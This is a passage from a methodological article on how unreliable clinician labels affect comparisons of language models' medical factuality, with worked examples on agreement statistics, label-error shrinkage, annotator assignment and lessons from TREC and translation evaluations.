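Smaller units also lowered agreement on some judgements. For relevance, meaning whether the text addressed the patient's question, kappa fell from 0.71 for whole answers to about 0.3 for sentences. A sentence that explains how a drug works may be relevant only because of the next sentence. Splitting therefore suits judgements that depend on one fact at a time. Kim and colleagues had already divided the responses into single statements, so splitting further would probably do little to improve agreement on their factuality labels.

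When context is missing, disagreements cluster on particular statements instead of particular annotators, and the annotators' written reasons rest on different assumptions. One Reddit user in Joseph and colleagues' study wrote that herbs help with "regulating the cycle". Some experts took this to mean reducing menstrual symptoms, and others skipping menstruation altogether. Another user recommended pineapple juice for sinus problems without saying whether it was supposed to work at once or over time.

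Better guidelines don't raise agreement much for claims like these. Joseph and colleagues revised their guidelines over three rounds, met with the experts for four hours, and gave them the full post and a summary of the patient group, treatment and outcome. Agreement remained low, and they conclude that a fact-checking system should ask the person what they meant before giving a verdict.

Annotators can't ask the model what it meant, but the team can show them the question and the surrounding sentences, and offer a label for statements that remain ambiguous. In the HealthBench analysis described at the beginning, physicians disagreed about twice as often when information was missing or the wording was ambiguous. A team with limited time should probably look for missing context before attributing disagreement to the medical content.

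### Slips and real clinical disagreement

Slips are mistakes that annotators would correct if they looked again. They follow no obvious pattern across topics, but may become more common late in a long session. The best test for slips is to have annotators relabel some of their own statements after a few weeks. Bologna and colleagues tried this with six answers per physician, which was too few for a firm conclusion. A few dozen statements with a reasonable number of rare labels would be more informative.

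Adjudication, in which a third person decides the disputed cases, works well for slips because the right answer is usually clear once someone points out the problem. In Kim and colleagues' dermatology evaluation, Cohen's kappa between the residents before adjudication was 0.50 on one criterion and 0.45 on the other. Measuring the reliability of the final labels would require a second senior dermatologist to settle the same disagreements independently.

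Adjudication improves only the labels it is applied to. If a third doctor had settled every split among the 972 double-labelled factuality statements, the other 94% of the labels would have stayed the same. A cheaper alternative to double-labelling every statement is to have a second doctor check only those labelled "non-factual", which would be about 1,600 statements if 10% of the labels are "non-factual". This would catch most of the factual statements wrongly labelled "non-factual", but none of the non-factual statements that the first doctor missed.

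Clinicians who really disagree, unlike those who have made a slip, give the same label when they repeat the task, can cite a guideline or trial to support it, and don't change it after hearing the other side. Their disagreements should also cluster in areas where national guidelines differ or the evidence is limited. Clinicians who haven't heard of a new guideline may also repeat their labels consistently, but they will usually change them once they read it.

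A team could remove real disagreement with a rule, such as requiring annotators to follow American guidelines. That is reasonable if the team is studying American patients and says so. Otherwise, the rule raises alpha by hiding disagreement between competent doctors. Adjudication has the same drawback, because the final label depends on which senior doctor the team asked.

It is better to keep these disagreements in the data, either with a "contested" label or by reporting how many clinicians chose each option. Each disputed statement then needs more than two clinicians, because a split between two could mean that the profession is evenly divided or that one of them holds an unusual view. Five or more opinions on each of a few dozen disputed statements would usually be enough to distinguish these cases, and would cost far less than adding annotators to the whole study.

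## Comparing models with moderately reliable factuality labels

The factuality labels that Kim and colleagues use to compare models are too unreliable to keep under Krippendorff's rule. The comparison can still be sound, because labels can be less reliable for comparing models than for judging a single statement. A doctor may wrongly reject one true statement in 50 whichever model wrote it, and that error largely cancels out when we subtract one model's score from another's. This argument depends on the error rate being the same for every model.

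### How label errors shrink a difference

Let t again be the true share of non-factual statements, h the doctors' sensitivity and f their false-alarm rate. The share they label non-factual, th + (1 − t)f, is the same as:

f + t(h − f)

If h and f are the same for two models, the first f cancels in the subtraction:

measured difference = true difference × (h − f)

The multiplier h − f equals sensitivity + specificity − 1. It is positive as long as doctors flag non-factual statements more often than factual ones. On average, the measured difference is then smaller than the true one but has the same sign.

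The published alpha of 0.512 is consistent with, for example, 10% "non-factual" labels, a specificity of 0.98 and a sensitivity of about 0.68. These error rates multiply the true gap between two models by 0.66, so a gap of 2 percentage points appears as 1.3.

As shown earlier, alpha alone can't identify these error rates. If the doctors' mistakes are independent and p is the share of "non-factual" labels, the earlier formula for alpha can be rewritten as (p − f)(h − p) / (p(1 − p)). For each false-alarm rate, this gives the sensitivity that produces an alpha of 0.512:

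| False alarms | Sensitivity | Multiplier | Truly non-factual | A true 2-point gap appears as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.56 | 0.56 | 18% | 1.1 |
| 2% | 0.68 | 0.66 | 12% | 1.3 |
| 3% | 0.76 | 0.73 | 10% | 1.5 |
| 4.9% | 1.00 | 0.95 | 5% | 1.9 |

The gap between the models keeps its sign in every row, but the true share of non-factual statements ranges from 5% to 18% with the same labels and alpha. Subtracting one model's rate from the other's cancels some of the label error in the gap, but that error remains in the absolute rates. "Model A made fewer errors than model B" is therefore a safer claim than "90% of model A's statements were factual". If the doctors also share some mistakes, alpha overstates their accuracy, and the multiplier could be below 0.56.

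A smaller gap is also harder to detect. Under the same assumptions, a study needs 1/alpha times as many statements as it would with perfect labels to have the same chance of detecting a small difference. For an alpha of 0.512, that is about twice as many, so the 15,970 factuality labels are worth roughly 8,200 perfect ones. (This treats statements as independent. If much of the noise comes from differences between queries, imperfect labels cost less.)

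### One annotator for all four responses

In Kim and colleagues' study, the same doctor judged all four responses to a query, so a strict doctor was strict with all four. The responses were in random order, and the doctor didn't know which model had written them or whether it had used retrieval.

In a hypothetical example, a strict annotator flags 90% of non-factual statements and 10% of factual ones. A lenient annotator flags 60% of non-factual statements and no factual ones.

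| Share labelled non-factual | Model A | Model B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 5% | 10% | 5 |
| Strict annotator | 14% | 18% | 4 |
| Lenient annotator | 3% | 6% | 3 |
| Each judges both models on half of the queries | 8.5% | 12% | 3.5 |
| Strict judges A, lenient judges B | 14% | 6% | −8 |

If their mistakes are independent, alpha for these two annotators is only about 0.33. Both still rank model A ahead, and model A also comes out ahead in the shared design. Only the last arrangement reverses the result, because it mixes the difference between the annotators with the difference between the models.

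*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) tested this design on machine translation. Three professional translators marked the errors in every system's translation of each of 181 documents, producing nearly 140,000 ratings. The researchers drew many simulated studies from these ratings and calculated the probability that a second study would put systems in the same order wherever the first had found a significant difference. Giving all the translations of a document to the same translator roughly doubled this probability for English to German, compared with unrestricted assignment.

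They also tried giving each translator equal numbers of translations from every system, but from different documents. This helped a lot, though generally less than keeping each document's translations together. Equal numbers cancel out a translator's general strictness, but not their reaction to a particular text. The medical equivalent of such a reaction might be an ophthalmologist whose limited knowledge of heart failure equally affects their judgements of four answers about it.

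Blinding may have been imperfect because GPT-4o and Llama cited their sources with numbers in the text when they used retrieval. If the doctors saw these numbers and the other responses had none, they could have guessed which responses used retrieval. A doctor who looks up a claim for the first response will also recognise it in the third, and the random order keeps this from always helping or hurting the same model.

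### The differences at stake

Kim and colleagues report factuality in two ways. The statement-level measure is the share of a response's statements that are factual, averaged over queries. At the response level, a response counts as factual only if every statement in it is factual.

| Model | Response level, no retrieval | Response level, retrieval | Change | Statement-level change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
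| GPT-4o | 68.0% | 62.0% | −6.0 points | −1.6 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5% | 38.5% | −1.0 point | −1.9 points |

With 200 queries, these response-level changes mean 12 fewer factual responses for GPT-4o and 2 fewer for Llama. The article doesn't give confidence intervals for any of the four changes, but we can estimate their widths.

The 12 responses are a net loss, so more than 12 changed if any improved. By the exact McNemar test, which Kim and colleagues use for similar comparisons elsewhere, a net loss of 12 is significant at the 5% level only if at most 30 responses changed, for example 21 for the worse and nine for the better. If the results with and without retrieval were unrelated, about 91 would change. The real number is probably lower because hard queries are hard with or without retrieval. But GPT-4o's settings also made its wording partly random, so some responses would have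 changed from factual to non-factual even between two runs of the same system. If 60 changed, the 95% interval for the difference would be about −13.5 to +1.5 points.

The 45 held-out journal cases can be used to estimate the uncertainty in statement-level factuality. On these cases, Llama's factuality was 3.6 points higher with improved retrieval than with standard retrieval, with an interval from −1.0 to 8.5. (This must be a statement-level difference, because a response-level difference across 45 responses would be a multiple of 2.2 points.) If the main study's results vary about as much from query to query, 200 queries would give a margin of about ±2.3 points, which is larger than Llama's 1.9-point fall. GPT-4o makes fewer errors, so its margin may be narrower, but it is still hard to be confident that a change of 1.6 points is real.

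All four changes are negative, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the two levels use the same labels. Exam questions with an answer key provide a check that doesn't depend on clinicians' labels. On 308 of these, retrieval lowered accuracy from 71.1% to 70.5% for GPT-4o (about two questions) and from 49.4% to 45.8% for Llama (about 11). But on a larger set of 2,374 questions from other sources, standard retrieval raised Llama's average accuracy by 2.1 points (0.0 to 4.1) and left GPT-4o's almost unchanged. The larger test gave the models 32 passages instead of 16, and choosing the right option isn't the same as writing only true statements. Still, its results are a reason to be cautious about claiming that retrieval generally makes these models less accurate.

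The comparison between the two models is much more secure. Without retrieval, GPT-4o had 57 more factual responses than Llama out of 200. Neither sampling error nor moderately unreliable labels could plausibly explain that difference.

### Errors that depend on the model

The subtraction argument fails if the doctors' error rates differ between models. Suppose model A writes fluently and model B writes clumsily, and doctors catch 50% of A's non-factual statements and 80% of B's, while wrongly flagging 2% of factual statements from either.

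| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly non-factual | 8% | 6% |
| Sensitivity | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Labelled non-factual | 5.8% | 6.7% |

Model A is worse by 2 points but looks better by almost 1. It looks better whenever the doctors' sensitivity to its errors is below about 0.60. False alarms can have the same effect. In the case with a specificity of 0.98 and a sensitivity of 0.68, a true gap of 2 points disappears if the two models' false-alarm rates differ by about 1.5 points.

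Retrieval could plausibly affect both rates. A model given a research abstract may repeat a true but obscure finding, which a doctor may reject as unverifiable, so its answers would look less factual than they are. A reference can also have the opposite effect by making a false statement more convincing. Kim and colleagues didn't measure either effect, and either could matter because the changes were only 1.6 and 1.9 points.

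The shared-annotator design cancels out a doctor's general strictness, but it doesn't correct for a doctor who is misled by fluent prose and so favours the more fluent of the four responses. A second doctor who is misled in the same way will agree with the first, so alpha can't reveal the problem either.

The patterned disagreement that Reidsma and Carletta warn about could distort a comparison in a similar way. If the same annotators had labelled both the training data for Kim and colleagues' evidence filter and the responses used to test it, the filter might have scored well by reproducing their labelling habits. This is less of a concern for the 3.6-point difference because, according to the paper's list of contributions, different people labelled the held-out journal cases.

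A team can test for model-dependent errors in two ways. The easier way is to count, separately for each model, how often the second annotator rejects the first one's "factual" and "non-factual" labels. A large difference between models suggests that the errors depend on the model, but the 972 double-labelled statements give only about 243 for each of the four setups, with perhaps 25 of those labelled "non-factual". This method also misses errors that both annotators make.

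The better test is to have specialists check a random sample of both labels for each setup, with time to consult the literature. This gives estimates of h and f for each setup, and the analyst can then correct the measured rates:

t = (p − f) / (h − f)

If 10% of labels are "non-factual", the false-alarm rate f is 2% and the sensitivity h is 0.68, then the corrected rate t is 0.08/0.66, or about 12%. The corrected rates are less precise than the raw ones because h and f are estimates. The specialists also have to check many "factual" labels, because missed errors can only be found among them.

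### All-or-nothing scoring

False alarms distort response-level scores much more than statement-level scores. If doctors wrongly flag 2% of factual statements, a faultless response with 20 statements has a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of having none flagged, so about a third of such responses fail.

GPT-4o's score without retrieval was 68.0%, slightly above this limit. If its responses had about 20 statements each, either its false-alarm rate was below 2% or the false alarms were clustered, as they would be if a few strict doctors produced most of them. A rate of 4.9% spread evenly would leave only 37% of faultless responses with no false alarms. This makes the last row of the earlier table unlikely, at least for GPT-4o, and suggests that missed errors were the bigger problem.

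Response-level scoring also shrinks differences more than statement-level scoring does. With a sensitivity of 0.68 and a 2% false-alarm rate, adding one real error to a faultless response lowers its chance of passing from 67% to about 22%. Perfect labels would show a fall of 100 points, but these show a fall of 45, so the multiplier for such changes is 0.45, compared with 0.66 for statements.

More worryingly, the score depends on length. Suppose that a model's responses each have 18 statements without retrieval and 22 with it, and that all of them are true. If doctors wrongly flag 2% of true statements, 69.5% of responses would pass without retrieval and 64.1% with it. This 5.4-point difference is almost as large as the 6.0 points that Kim and colleagues report for GPT-4o, even though it comes from length alone. Real errors also accumulate with length, so a longer response can be less likely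 to be free of errors even if its statements are just as reliable.

A response-level comparison needs the average number of statements per response for each setup. Statement-level scores are safer for comparing models, although a patient may reasonably care more about whether the whole answer is free of errors.

### Rankings in search and translation studies

Search engine researchers have studied this problem for decades, because people often disagree about which documents are relevant to a query. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has many search systems answer the same queries, then ranks the systems using human relevance labels. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) found that different people's labels produced very similar rankings, despite substantial disagreement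 about individual documents.

Kendall's tau is the usual measure of similarity between rankings. It is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they agree on half of the pairs of systems. A slide from NIST gives an average tau of 0.938 between rankings from different sets of labels, so about 97% of pairs kept their order.

A more recent TREC evaluation is closer to Kim and colleagues' work because it used full, partial and no support labels. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared human labels with GPT-4o's for 45 submitted systems that answer questions with citations. On 22 of the 36 topics, the human judges worked from scratch and gave the same label as GPT-4o for 56% of 6,742 pairs of a sentence and a cited passage. The published counts imply a nominal alpha of about 0.32, well below 0.512. But tau between the system rankings from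 human and GPT-4o labels was above 0.79, so roughly nine in ten pairs of systems kept their order.

The absolute scores were much less stable. With half credit for partial support, the overall score was 53% using the humans' labels and 64% using GPT-4o's.

This is encouraging, but the analogy with Kim and colleagues' study has limits. The comparison was between people and a language model, not between two clinicians, and it covered only the first citation in each sentence. The human judges were stricter than GPT-4o. When another person re-examined 537 disagreements, that person sided with GPT-4o more often than with the original judge, so some of the disagreement may have come from careless human labels. (On the other 14 topics, exact agreement was 72%, but there the judges saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own.)

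The biggest difference is the size of the gaps. Some of the 45 systems differed by more than 20 points, while retrieval changed statement-level factuality by less than 2. Riley and colleagues found that easily distinguished systems dominate tau, so they preferred a stricter measure. With 45 systems there are 990 pairs, so a tau of 0.79 still means that about 100 pairs are ranked in opposite orders, probably mostly the close ones. A high tau therefore supports the comparison of GPT-4o with Llama much better than the comparison of either model with and without retrieval.

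Tau can also be high when the rank of one type of system depends on who the annotators are. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) had eight researchers relabel documents for 43 queries from a 2019 TREC collection, with two assigned to each query. Agreement with the original labels was low, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.3 even when the labels were reduced to relevant and not relevant, but tau between the old and new system rankings was 0.897. However, systems that used GPT-4o to reorder the results of a keyword search fell significantly in the ranking, while some smaller models consistently rose. This resembles model-dependent error, because changing the annotators helped some kinds of system and hurt others.

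Rankings of systems can be more consistent than the judgements behind them. In Riley and colleagues' study, the average tau between two translators' rankings was 0.40 for German and 0.29 for Chinese on a single document, but 0.69 and 0.85 over all the documents that both had rated. Averaging over documents removes much of the disagreement about particular translations, but it does not remove a translator's consistent preference for one system's style.

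### What a second or third label adds

Averaging two labels would raise reliability from 0.512 to about 0.68, and averaging three would raise it to about 0.76, according to the Spearman–Brown formula given earlier. The formula assumes that the doctors' mistakes are independent, so the real gains would be smaller if doctors tend to make the same ones.

Averaging the doctors' labels makes the estimated gap less variable but doesn't undo the shrinkage. A true 2-point gap appears as about 1.3 points both in each doctor's labels and in their average.

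A majority vote reduces the shrinkage. With three independent labels, a sensitivity of 0.68 rises to 0.76 and a false-alarm rate of 2% falls to about 0.1%, so a true 2-point gap appears as 1.5 points. The vote affects response-level scores much more, as 98% of faultless responses with 20 statements would pass instead of 67%. The third doctor has to label only the statements on which the first two disagree, about 9% here, so each statement needs about 2.1 labels on average.

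For comparing average scores, though, labelling responses to new queries is usually more useful than labelling the same statements again. A second label for all 15,970 statements would improve precision as much as adding about 32% more independent statements, whereas the same number of labels on responses to 200 new queries would double the sample. Riley and colleagues found the same trade-off in translation, where rankings were consistently more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings each for half as many documents.

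Each new query needs an expert answer and four more responses to read, which this calculation leaves out. A study that scores whole responses may also gain more from a majority vote than from extra queries with the same false alarms. But for statement-level factuality, it seems sensible to double-label enough statements to estimate alpha and use the rest of the budget for new queries.

### Rerunning the comparison with the second labels

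If two annotators have labelled all the responses to a set of queries, the most direct check is to repeat the comparison with the second annotator's labels. Parry and colleagues, following Voorhees, mix the two sets. They randomly pick one annotator's labels for each query, rank the systems using the mixed set, and repeat this 10,000 times. The swap probability for two systems is the share of repetitions in which their less frequent order occurs, so it lies between 0 and 0.5.

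An invented example with three queries is small enough to work out in full. The table shows how much retrieval changed the share of factual statements according to each annotator:

| Query | First annotator | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −15 points | −5 points |
| 2 | 0 | +10 |
| 3 | −10 | 0 |
| Average | −8.3 | +1.7 |

There are eight ways to choose one annotator per query. Retrieval looks worse in seven of them and better only when all three labels come from the second annotator, so the swap probability is one in eight. It is important to use the same annotator for every response to a query, because choosing separately for each response would bring back the differences in strictness that the shared design removes.

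The swap probability covers only disagreement between annotators. To include the uncertainty from the choice of queries, the analyst can draw the queries with replacement in each repetition and then pick an annotator for each. If the sign of the difference changes often only when the queries are also resampled, more queries would help more than better labels.

The check would have little power on Kim and colleagues' data. If the 972 double-labelled statements came from about 12 whole queries, the margin of error on a statement-level difference would be around ±9 points, several times the size of the changes they report. If the statements came from scattered responses, hardly any query would have a full second set of labels.

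Simulating the missing second labels from the overall rates at which second annotators changed the first labels gives a misleading result. If 10% of the labels are "non-factual", a second annotator would change about 44% of these and 5% of the "factual" ones. Applying these rates to both models shrinks the measured gap by about half, whereas a real second annotator with the same error rates would find the same gap on average. The rates have to be estimated separately for each setup, and 243 statements per setup are too few to do that well. A team that wants to rerun its comparison should therefore plan from the start to have a second doctor judge all four responses to a random selection of queries.
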